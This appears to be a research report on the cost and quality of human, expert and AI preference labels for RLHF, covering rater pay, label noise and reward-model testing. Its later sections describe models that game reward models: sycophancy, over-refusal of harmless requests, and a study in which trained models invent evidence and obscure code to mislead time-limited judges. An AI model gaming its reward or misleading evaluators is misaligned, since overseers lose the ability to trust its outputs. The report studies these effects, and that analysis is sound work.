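Skipping can lower quality even when every rater behaves sensibly. For example, half of a project's raters might be careful and skip half of the long items because they can't finish them in time, while the other half guess and never skip. The careful raters would then supply only a third of the judgements on long items. The developer would see the expected number of judgements and no sign that most of those on long items came from raters who guessed. Skipping could instead raise quality if the vendor sent skipped items to specialists with more time. The survey didn't ask where skipped items went.

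The former Outlier worker gave the clearest account of pressure to satisfy reviewers. The worker was a business expert, but a reviewer without that expertise marked the work down. Managers discouraged appeals because of the labour involved and advised producing more good work to raise the average. The worker also said the company treated subjective projects as objective. A rater in that position can protect a score by predicting the reviewer's opinion, as in the theory of agreement checks.

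Instead of fines, vendors rely mainly on the threat of losing future work, and sudden suspensions weaken that threat. Suppose a job pays $300 a week more than the alternative. A rater who expects it to last another 50 weeks would lose $15,000 if dismissed, but one who expects it to end in two weeks would lose only $600. Careful work also offers less protection if automated systems suspend people by mistake. Another former Outlier worker suspected this had happened after three months without access, and got the account back only when a manager intervened.

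Vendors could test some of these effects with records they already keep. Outlier's timers and Mercor's monitoring software record how long people work, and the finished data includes their choices. If raters pick the longer response more often as a deadline approaches, even among items of similar difficulty, the time limit is probably changing the labels. None of these surveys, articles or lawsuits includes such a comparison.

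## Comparisons of expert, general and AI raters

A developer can ask a professional, a general rater or another AI model which of two responses is better. Their prices differ so much that the choice largely determines how many pairs of responses the developer can afford to have rated and which of those a professional sees.

### Advertised pay in late 2026

AITraining.jobs collects adverts from the job boards of vendors and similar platforms. In early December 2026, its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $50 an hour for all AI training work, based on 3,262 advertised rates. Its *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $60 for coding. For medicine and law, the table gives the lowest and highest platform medians in *The AI Training Rate Card*, also from AITraining.jobs, for the four weeks to December 4. The row for a general rater comes from a single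 advert by the vendor micro1 for someone to evaluate prompts and responses.

| Work | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|
| All AI training work | Median $50, typically $35 to $150 |
| General rater, one advert | $40 to $70 |
| Coding | Median $60, typically $35 to $140 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI |
| Law | $20 at RWS TrainAI Community to $141 at IXO |

In October, recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, nearly three times the highest platform median for law. PYMNTS also lists rates of $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. It reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific.

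Adverts are a weak guide to what raters earn. The medians are based on advertised rates and aren't weighted by people hired or hours worked, and 54 of the 350 coding roles gave no rate. AITraining.jobs can earn a commission when readers sign up through its links. In a 2025 survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, workers reported a median of $15 an hour, less than a third of the advertised $50, although the adverts include many specialist jobs. The rates for doctors and lawyers also cover any work a platform might give them, not just comparisons.

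Advertised pay for the same kind of work also varies widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs calculates that, among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Some of that gap may reflect differences in qualifications, but a developer can't assume that a vendor charging more pays its experts more.

### What one expert hour buys

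Suppose a doctor earns $180 an hour and each human judgement takes six minutes. In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert puts the cost of an AI label at less than $0.01, compared with $1 to more than $10 for a human preference label. The table uses $0.01 per AI label.

| Who judges | Cost of one judgement | Judgements for $180 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor at $180 an hour | $18.00 | 10 |
| Coder at $60 an hour | $6.00 | 30 |
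| General rater at $50 an hour | $5.00 | 36 |
| General rater at $15 an hour | $1.50 | 120 |
| AI model | $0.01 | 18,000 |

These figures cover only pay and the cost of running the model. If the vendor keeps a third of the price, as Mercor roughly does, the doctor's hour costs the developer $270. That would buy 27,000 AI labels, though someone would also have to prepare that many items to label.

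The measure of information used earlier, n(2q − 1)², gives a rough comparison, by which a developer would almost never hire a doctor. Ten judgements from a doctor who is always right score 10. To match them, the 36 general judgements must be right 76% of the time, the 120 cheaper ones 64% of the time, and the 18,000 AI labels just over 51% of the time.

But the measure assumes random errors. General raters who can't recognise a dangerous dose may consistently choose the more confident answer, and collecting more of their judgements won't correct this bias. Experts are most valuable on items where cheaper raters tend to make the same error. NVIDIA used specialists selectively in this way for HelpSteer3-Preference.

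### Experts and general raters on the same items

Each item in the public dataset MultiPref has two judgements from general raters and two from raters classed as experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used the dataset's 10,461 items to compare the two groups. According to Zhang and colleagues, all 189 raters came from Prolific, and the project judged their expertise by their education. The comparison is therefore between more and less qualified online workers, and it can't show what a practising doctor would add.

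The two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as a disagreement. Jha doesn't give the same figure for general raters, but it can be estimated from the other results. On 2,885 items, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two general raters, which means general raters agreed on about 55% of the items on which the experts agreed. If they agreed on 40% of the items that divided the experts, their overall agreement rate would be about 48%, compared with 49.9% for the experts. There is no sign in the dataset that experts agreed with each other much more often than general raters did.

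On the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two general raters did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, so replacing one group with the other would reverse those labels. On another 14.4% of these items, one pair called a tie and the other picked a winner. Across the whole dataset, the reversal rate ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how disagreements within a pair are settled.

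Jha found that the groups differed about as often when the two models that wrote the responses were far apart in quality as when they were well matched. A developer who reserves experts for close comparisons may therefore miss differences in the rest.

Averages hid these differences, and expert and general raters ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order. General raters may therefore be good enough for comparing a handful of models. But Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching groups would change the order if ten models were spread over the same range. Reward models also learn from individual labels, so a matching ranking offers little reassurance to a developer buying training data.

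*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), by a team that included staff at the Chinese AI company Baichuan, reports a smaller comparison. Two groups judged 209 items covering general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. One group consisted of highly educated internal raters with several rounds of training, and the other of people hired from the general public. Their answers matched 70% of the time, or 77% counting only items with a preference rather than a tie. The groups chose opposite winners on 4.5% of items, and on the remaining 25.5% one group saw a difference that the other did not.

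That 70% is less worrying given how often people disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged some of the same items again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the items tested how models use personal information. Still, if a person's own choices are this unstable, two groups could agree 70% of the time even if neither was much less careful than the other.

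MultiPref and the Baichuan comparison both show that hiring different people changes the labels. Neither had an answer key, so they don't show whose labels are more accurate.

### Where an answer can be checked

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) came closer to testing accuracy with *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test they built at Meta for AI models that judge answers to questions about images. They hired experts in mathematics and 30 university subjects, as well as raters for general topics, through Surge AI at $250 an hour. Three people judged each item.

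In the pilot rounds, all three gave the same yes-or-no verdict on whether a response was correct 61% of the time. When three people split two to one, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so the agreement rate between two raters was

0.61 + 0.39/3 = 0.74

InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time on which response was better. Raters should agree more easily on correctness than on preference, so paying $250 an hour did not by itself produce unusually high agreement.

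Yasunaga and colleagues improved agreement by telling annotators to look for major errors and omissions and to ignore debatable points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Unanimity rose to 75%, which corresponds to an agreement rate of 83%. Some of that gain may come from asking a narrower question, since annotators could now agree by ignoring the same doubtful detail.

Another part of the project provides the clearest evidence for the value of expertise. Yasunaga and colleagues collected responses that reached the right answer to a subject or mathematics question, and asked experts to check the reasoning. The team discarded 40% of the responses because of flaws the experts found. A program that checked only the final answer would have accepted all of the responses. General raters did not review the same responses, so it is unclear how many of the flaws they would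 have caught.

This kind of checking is feasible for a test set but not for a large training set. If three experts paid $250 an hour each spend six minutes on an item, that item costs $75 to label. A test set of a thousand items would cost $75,000, while labelling the 1.4 million comparisons used for Llama 2 this way would have cost more than $100 million.

### AI feedback as a budget choice

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early comparison of human and AI labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4 and a human label $0.67, about 11 times as much. At the prices Lambert gives for late 2026, a human label costs at least 100 times as much as an AI label and can cost over 1,000 times as much.

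Lee and colleagues took existing human preference data from OpenAI and Anthropic and had Google's PaLM 2 label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, used both to train language models, and asked people to evaluate the results.

| Human evaluation | Trained with AI labels | Trained with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred over those of the starting model | 71% | 73% |
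| Helpful answers preferred over those of the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Answers judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators showed no significant preference between the models trained on AI and human labels, for either summaries or helpful answers. But the human labels were not a demanding standard, because most items in both datasets had only one rater, and Anthropic's raters had agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. The experiment shows that AI labels could replace ordinary purchased judgements on these tasks, but not that they could replace a careful expert's.

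How a developer asks for AI labels can matter more than their price. *HRLAIF* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to label nine responses to each prompt. The simplest method cost ¥0.32 per prompt and was right on 56% of mathematics items, barely better than guessing. A method with several stages cost ¥0.35 and was right on 80%. By the information measure, each mathematics label carried about 29 times as much information for roughly 9% more money. Three human judgements on a single pair cost ¥6.3. Current models are far better at mathematics, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but a developer can still often improve cheap labels by spending slightly more on each.

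Cheap labels also lose value as the budget grows. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* tested this using a small language model's labels, each costing a tenth as much as an accurate one. When the budget could buy at most 64 accurate labels, buying only cheap ones worked best. A mixture worked best when it could buy between 256 and 1,024, and buying only accurate labels worked best above that. The model learned most of what it could from cheap labels fairly quickly, so adding more helped little.

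The tasks were simple classifications with right answers, so these thresholds don't transfer directly to preference data. More capable models needed fewer accurate labels. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy on one multiple-choice test with ten examples. If the same holds for preferences, a small set of excellent labels becomes a better choice as models improve.

### Sending only some items to people

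Instead of choosing one kind of rater for a whole dataset, a developer can decide item by item. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes a method from the research institute Ai2 that predicts where human labels are worth buying. It works as follows:

1. Collect both human and GPT-4 labels for the items in MultiPref.
2. Make many mixed datasets, each using human labels for some items and GPT-4 labels for the rest.
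3. Train a reward model on each mixture and record its score on RewardBench.
4. Count the human-labelled items in each mixture that have particular features, such as a long prompt or two similar responses.
5. Fit a formula that predicts the RewardBench score from those counts.
6. For a new dataset, simulate many ways of dividing the items between people and the AI model, and choose the division with the highest predicted score.

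The features describe the prompt and responses, so the developer can calculate them before buying any labels. The formula is a quadratic regression. In a simplified version with one feature, it is

predicted score = a + bn + cn²

where n is the number of items with that feature that go to people. One more human label changes the predicted score by about b + 2cn. If b is positive and c is negative, the first human labels on such items help most, and further ones eventually do harm.

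A reward model trained on the best mixture of human and AI labels beat one trained on fully human MultiPref labels, using about 37% of the human annotations. If each item gets one judgement, at illustrative prices of $5 from a person or $0.01 from a model, labelling all 10,461 items by hand costs about $52,300, while sending 37% to people and the rest to a model costs about $19,400. That saving excludes the cost of building the predictor, which needed human labels for the whole dataset and many trained reward models, so the method saves money only when a developer reuses the predictor on new data.

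Miranda reports similar patterns on other datasets, including HelpSteer2. But the method selects mixtures by their predicted RewardBench score and was also tested on RewardBench, so some of its advantage could be specific to that benchmark. Lee and colleagues had earlier combined human and AI feedback without improving on human feedback alone, which suggests that how developers combine them matters.

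Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or made moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that a model can handle the simple items, while the most complex may be as hard for people as for a model. The human labels came from general raters and Prolific's screened experts. A specialist might do better on the most complex items, but the experiment did not test that.

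### Shared bias and random noise

Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias". People make many scattered errors, while an AI model tends to repeat the same ones.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that when four AI judges assessed answers to legal questions, the resulting preference pairs hardly depended on which judge supplied the labels. A developer would therefore gain little by paying for all four. The judges' agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, since they could share a mistake.

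High agreement can also be partly due to chance. The judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether the source documents supported an answer, but they labelled 86% of answers as fully supported. Two judges who assigned that label at random at the same rate would agree at least 74% of the time.

Small changes in the request can shift AI labels in one direction. Jha asked a model for the same judgements in two output formats and got the same answer on only 47.2% of 500 items. Changing the format switched the preference from response A to response B on 146 items and from B to A on three. Swapping the order of the responses reversed between 24% and 45% of three AI judges' choices. Lee and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which reduces this problem. Doing so doubles the cost, but the cost is still small. Jha's judges were open models that ran on a single workstation,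 so leading models may be more stable.

All three judges also matched the general raters in MultiPref more often than they matched the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because the judges' developers trained them on preferences from general raters, though Jha did not test this explanation. If they did, AI feedback would transfer the preferences of earlier low-cost raters to new models.

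In the Baichuan comparison, by contrast, GPT-4 agreed with the trained internal raters on 64% of 85 items and with the outside raters on 44%. The items included mathematics and logic, where a capable model should agree with whoever is right, whereas many MultiPref prompts are open-ended. Yan and colleagues compare the 64% with the 70% agreement between their two human groups and conclude that AI labels are less consistent with experts. That comparison is biased against GPT-4 because the researchers chose the 85 items mainly from cases on which the human groups had disagreed.

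A simple calculation shows how bias and noise trade off. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two otherwise similar responses. With n independent human judgements, the typical error in the estimate is at most 0.5/√n. An AI judge that overstates the preference by an amount b has an error of b however many labels it produces. The two are equal when

n = 0.25/b²

If the AI judge is off by ten percentage points, 25 human judgements give as good an estimate as unlimited AI labels. If it is off by five points, 100 human judgements are needed, and if it is off by one point, 2,500. A small human sample is therefore a cheap way to detect large biases, but removing small ones may not be worth the money.

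The human sample has to be independent of the AI labels. If raters consult a chatbot, or if the vendor's AI reviewer rejects judgements that differ from its own, the sample can have the same bias as the AI labels. Human raters can also share a bias, as OpenAI's did in 2019. A developer also has to know which patterns to look for, since a reward model can learn many that nobody thought to test.

### From comparisons to grading criteria

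In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly bought expert time for work other than rating. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on data workers, attributes the shift to the limits of ratings, because chatbots trained on them had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Models improved faster at programming, because software can test whether code runs. A financial analysis has no such test, so developers paid professionals to write detailed criteria for good work. On one Mercor project, workers spent several hours on each task, writing a realistic request, an ideal answer and a list of criteria.

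Other experts help build task environments, in which a model carries out a job using simulated software. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that engineers build the software, while doctors, lawyers or finance professionals design the tasks, write solutions and specify how to score the results. Scoring may use written criteria or a strict automatic check. Expert contracts usually last at least three months, about twice as long as the six-week preference purchase that Lambert describes. A copy of a website for models to practise on often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Developers can reuse these environments for later models.

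Reuse is also one reason an expert's time can be better spent writing criteria than comparing responses. Suppose a lawyer earns $141 an hour. A six-minute comparison costs $14.10, so three hours spent writing a request, an answer and criteria cost as much as 30 comparisons. Each comparison covers two existing responses and becomes less useful as the model changes. An AI grader can apply the criteria to any later answer to the same request, and at $0.01 each, 10,000 scores cost $100. However, the criteria cover only one request, while the 30 comparisons could cover 30. An error in the criteria also affects every score, not just one label.

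Pairwise judgement is still useful for qualities that people can recognise more easily than define. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with separate training for tasks that have checkable answers. Experts also still compare finished work in evaluations. Kourabi and Patel explain that in GDPval, an OpenAI test covering 44 occupations, experts choose between a model's work and a human professional's.

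If developers grade checkable tasks against criteria and give easy comparisons to AI models, the comparisons left for people will be harder to agree on. Style, complexity and unclear prompts already influenced more than 75% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined. The agreement rate among a vendor's raters could then fall even if they worked as carefully as before. A contract that still required the old rate would push them to predict each other's answers.

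## Tests of reward models trained on imperfect labels

Raters may hurry, guess or try to predict a reviewer's opinion. How much this harms the finished model depends on what a reward model learns from their judgements and what the language model then learns from the reward model.

### How guessing shrinks the score gap

Suppose careful raters prefer response A 90% of the time, but 30% of all judgements are coin-flip guesses. The share of judgements for A is then

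0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. Careful judgements give a gap of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and the mixture gives ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27. The next table shows the same calculation for closer and clearer items.

| Careful raters prefer A | True gap | Gap with 30% guesses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 30% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.27 | 42% |
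| 99% | 4.60 | 1.68 | 63% |

A stays ahead in every row, so a reward model with enough data still ranks the responses correctly. But the score gap shrinks most where the preference is clearest. When 30% of the labels are guesses, even a response that every careful rater rejects is chosen 15% of the time, so no gap can exceed 1.73. As a result, the model scores a terrible answer only slightly below a poor one.

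Smaller gaps also weaken later training. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, ideal training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/β). At β = 1, a reward model trained on careful judgements gives a factor of 9, and one trained on the mixture gives about 3.5. Lowering β to 0.58 for the mixture would restore the factor of 9 on this item, but the factor on the 99% item would be about 18, compared with 99 from careful judgements at β = 1.

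Shen and colleagues saw this shrinkage when they flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained four reward models on each. The reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. A 30% flip rate is severe. It is equivalent to guessing on 60% of items, because half of all guesses are right.

However, the share of accuracy that reward models keep makes them look more robust than they are. A model that fell from 65% accuracy to 50%, which is pure guessing, would still keep 77% of its accuracy. On one dataset, the noise improved the match between predicted probabilities and results because the original reward model had been overconfident.

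### Shared shortcuts point the wrong way

Now suppose the hurried raters don't flip a coin but always pick the longer response. The learned gap depends on which response that is.

| Careful raters prefer A | Gap if hurried raters guess | Gap if A is longer | Gap if B is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.27 | 2.59 | 0.53 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.94 | −0.32 |

In the last cell, only 42% of judgements favour A, so the reward model learns to score B higher. Buying 10,000 such judgements instead of 100 makes the estimate more precise, but the preference it estimates is still wrong.

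Bradley-Terry training assumes that raters' answers match the population's preferences on average, as Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) state in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They compare this to a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the true weight 1,198, because high guesses offset low ones. When raters all favour longer answers, or summaries copied from the source text as in OpenAI's 2019 project, their errors don't offset one another.

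The RM-Bench test can reveal a bias of this kind. In its hard category, the worse response has the more impressive style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that an earlier Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters chose correctly on only 42.1% of these items, compared with 88.9% in the easy category. The same model scored 94.3% on RewardBench. Random label noise can pull accuracy down towards 50%, but it can't explain a score as low as 42.1%. The model's training data mixed human and synthetic preferences, so the result doesn't show that hurried raters caused the bias.

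### How noisy test labels cap measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it agrees with labels it hasn't seen. Those labels contain mistakes too. If the reward model is right with probability a, a test label is right with probability t, and their errors are independent, then

measured accuracy = at + (1 − a)(1 − t)

In the simple model used earlier, raters who agree 73% of the time are each right 84% of the time. A perfect reward model would then score 84%. One that is right 90% of the time would score 77%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 70%. A true difference of ten points shows up as seven in the scores, so a developer needs about twice as many test items to detect it.

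A reward model's measured accuracy can also be too high. If the same hurried raters label both the training and test sets, learning their shortcut raises the model's score. A small test set labeled by careful raters with more time would avoid this.

Readers often can't work out how much human disagreement limits a reward model's score. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers. The best-tested Skywork reward model agreed with people on 81.2% of items in the company's own test. The room for improvement depends on how often careful people would agree with each other on those items.

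### What happens when researchers add errors

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran an early systematic test of label noise. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They then used a language model with 770 million parameters to generate eight responses to each prompt, and grouped the responses into four pairs. They labelled the pairs using the reward model's scores, introduced errors at rates from 5% to 50%, and trained the smaller model on the noisy pairs with DPO.

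The effect was measured by the trained model's win rate, which is how often the large reward model preferred its answer to the starting model's. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the noise rate was above 40%. At 45% noise, the trained model still won more than half the time, but at 50%, where labels were completely random, it did slightly worse than the starting model.

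By the information measure n(2q − 1)², a noise rate of 30% removes 84% of the information. Yet noise had only a small effect on the win rate, which suggests that the dataset held far more labels than the model needed. If each of the 93,000 training entries for summarisation supplied four pairs, there were about 372,000 pairs, and 45% noise would leave as much information as about 3,700 clean ones. For a developer with only a few thousand expert judgements, the win rate could fall at much lower noise rates.

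Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of error: flips at the same rate on every pair, flips that were more common on close pairs, and random errors in the scores. At equal rates, all three did similar harm. None of these errors favoured a trait such as length, so the result doesn't extend to shortcuts that annotators share.

Filtering helped with the second and third kinds of error. The filter kept only pairs for which the large reward model gave the better response a probability of at least 80%. This removed more than half the data and still improved the trained model. It did not help with uniform flips, which were just as common among the pairs that were kept. However, the filter used the same large reward model that determined the correct labels, and a real developer has no such model. On human data, it would also discard pairs on which people disagree because they want different things.

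Newer experiments show similar resilience to random labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1 scored 75.7% on RewardBench and 62.9% on RM-Bench after training on a version of HelpSteer2 with half its labels random. With entirely random labels, it scored 53.2% and 45.2%, close to chance. Accuracy held up best on safety items, staying at or above 74% on RewardBench under every condition except fully random labels. This may be because those preferences are clearer, or because the underlying language model could already recognise harmful answers.

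Many researchers still add label errors uniformly at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swaps the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs to represent labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Uniform swaps can represent accidental clicks, but they represent subjective disagreement poorly because it clusters on particular items. *PLC-DPO* (2026) also swaps responses at random, in 5% to 30% of pairs. The labels in its main dataset come from AI ratings, so even the version with no added noise contains an unknown number of errors.

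Other researchers have begun to model labeling errors that depend on the item. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance that a label is flipped depends on the content of the pair and the relation between its two responses. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Time limits would probably also make errors depend on the item, because a five-minute limit matters more for a long technical answer than for a joke.

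An average noise rate can hide such clustering. If raters guess on the technical questions, which make up a fifth of a dataset, and make no mistakes on the rest, only 10% of all labels are wrong, a rate that looks harmless in these experiments. But the technical labels carry no information, so a reward model trained on them would have to judge technical answers by what it learned from other data.

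### Over-optimization

Later training adds a second problem by steering the language model towards whatever scores well, including responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking when the language model exploits a specific flaw.

Even random errors in a reward model tend to inflate the score of the response it ranks highest. Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a prompt, and true quality and the reward model's error vary independently and by equal amounts. On average, the top response will score 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean. Choosing it improves quality by only 1.25 standard deviations, and the rest of the difference is error.

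A systematic error can undo the improvement. In an invented example, users benefit from some extra detail and then tire of it, but the reward model adds one point for every 100 extra words. If x is the extra length in hundreds of words, true quality is x − x²/4 and the score is 2x − x²/4.

| Extra words | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
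| 300 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 400 | 0 | 4.00 |

The reward model's score keeps rising up to 400 extra words, where users are no better off than at the start. Raters may have compared too few answers that long to correct the error. A penalty for drift can stop training near 200 extra words, but the developer needs another measure of quality to set the penalty, because the score keeps rising after quality begins to fall.

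Anthropic says that leading models are known to exploit biases in reward models, and that this contributes to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Lambert describes over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests, as a form of over-optimization.

Developers can correct for a bias they know about, such as a preference for long answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe that uses no new human labels, scores a model's answers with a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model and subtracts a penalty that grows with length. Its developers also track rewards on a separate set of prompts. One labelling project can affect language models that other teams train, since any error in Skywork's reward model could pass to them. The length penalty would limit only errors related to length.

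*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not reliably produce stronger language models. Accuracy measures only how often a reward model scores the preferred response higher. It ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, which shrinks when annotators guess, and it covers only the responses in the test.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), training with a Skywork reward model that ranked near the top of RewardBench improved a language model's results on three benchmarks but worsened them on IFEval and FollowBench, which test instruction following. Feedback from checklists gave better results on most benchmarks, even though specialised reward models did much better on RewardBench.

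### Cleaning data in Skywork-Reward-V2

The Skywork team tested whether careful human work is worth the cost when cheap preference data is plentiful. It gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, and more than 99% of those pairs contained text from language models. The team kept 26 million pairs after cleaning.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, and language models labelled a larger set using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human-checked pairs. It then looked for new pairs resembling those the reward model got wrong and repeated the process, for a total of eight rounds. The second stage was automatic and used two reward models, the best so far and one trained only on human-checked pairs, to decide which remaining pairs to keep, relabel or discard.

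In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved on the starting reward model. With cleaned data, scores rose steadily, with the largest gains in the second stage, which added the most pairs. A reward model with eight billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 cleaned pairs (1.8% of the mixture), beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion. Adding the discarded pairs back with their labels reversed improved results further, which suggests that many of the original labels were systematically wrong.

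This result is strong evidence against buying preference pairs in bulk without checking them. But the 12 million pairs were mostly synthetic data from many sources, so it doesn't show how a vendor's unchecked human judgements would perform.

In a smaller experiment that more closely resembles a buyer's decision, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help. The starting reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

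| What annotators had | Score after adding their work | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full rules, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided judgements could be chance. The gain from the full procedure is too large to be chance. The team doesn't report how long each version took. If the full procedure took five minutes a pair and unaided judgement took one, the same wages would buy five times as many unaided judgements. The experiment didn't test whether that many would match the full procedure's gain. In a separate comparison, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while human filtering added 2.3.

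*Skywork-Reward-V2* turns these results into budgeting advice:

1. Choose a target benchmark score and estimate from the published curve how many cleaned pairs it requires.
2. Pay first for human-checked pairs, of which roughly 100,000 should be enough.
3. Spend the rest on AI labels and automatic filtering.
4. Stop when another million cleaned pairs adds less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points.

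The human part would cost $10,000 to $70,000 at Skywork's estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, or $500,000 at the $5 per judgement used earlier. The advice also depends on a curve from one collection of data, and a developer with other prompts might not get the same curve.

The team also used several of the reward models to train the same two language models and averaged the results on four chat benchmarks.

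| Reward model used in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only example answers | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The earlier small reward model made Llama worse and Qwen better, so a reward model's value depends partly on the language model it is used to train. The new reward model gave the best results of those compared for both Llama and Qwen. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human checking, because the new reward model was also trained on far more data.

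Skywork's annotators prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs, followed guidelines written by language models, and discarded pairs when they couldn't decide. The team acknowledges that this may miss minority preferences. It also found in early experiments that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting. The procedure is therefore better evidence about tasks with right answers than about matters of taste.

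### Judges with three or ten minutes

If training exploits errors that people miss, the trained model's output should be harder for people to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long passages and programming problems. For the passages, 35 people from Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, while a model argued for one of them. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 otherwise. For the programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it.

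Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the passage task, one trained on human evaluations of arguments about such passages and the other on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate the simple checks students had used in a pilot. They compared judgements on 250 questions per task before and after training.

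| Task and reward | Rise in approval of answers | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges' approval rose after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers about the passages and wrote programs that were harder to read. The judges put in as much effort as before, still using the full three minutes on passages and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

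These time limits applied only to the people testing the models. The human evaluations used to train the task-specific reward model had no time limit, so the experiment can't show that hurried training labels make a model misleading.

A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the results. They found that the code had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions they checked could not be answered from what remained, so the language model could rarely find the right answer. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

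According to the full critique on ICLR Blogposts, the team restored the passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, then repeated the training with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setting. When the team cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the reward hacking also depended on the older setup.

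The critique covers only one of the three settings in full, and its team did not repeat the human tests. In programming, the team found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut off. A limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code that students found hard to read.

Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that many companies also cut long texts during training. It said it had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. This fairly describes some rating work, but a reward model trained on hurried judgements would normally still see the passage. Together, the two studies suggest that training rewards persuasion when neither the language model nor its grader can identify the right answer. They don't show how often ordinary preference training creates that situation.

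### Consistent answers can measure the wrong thing

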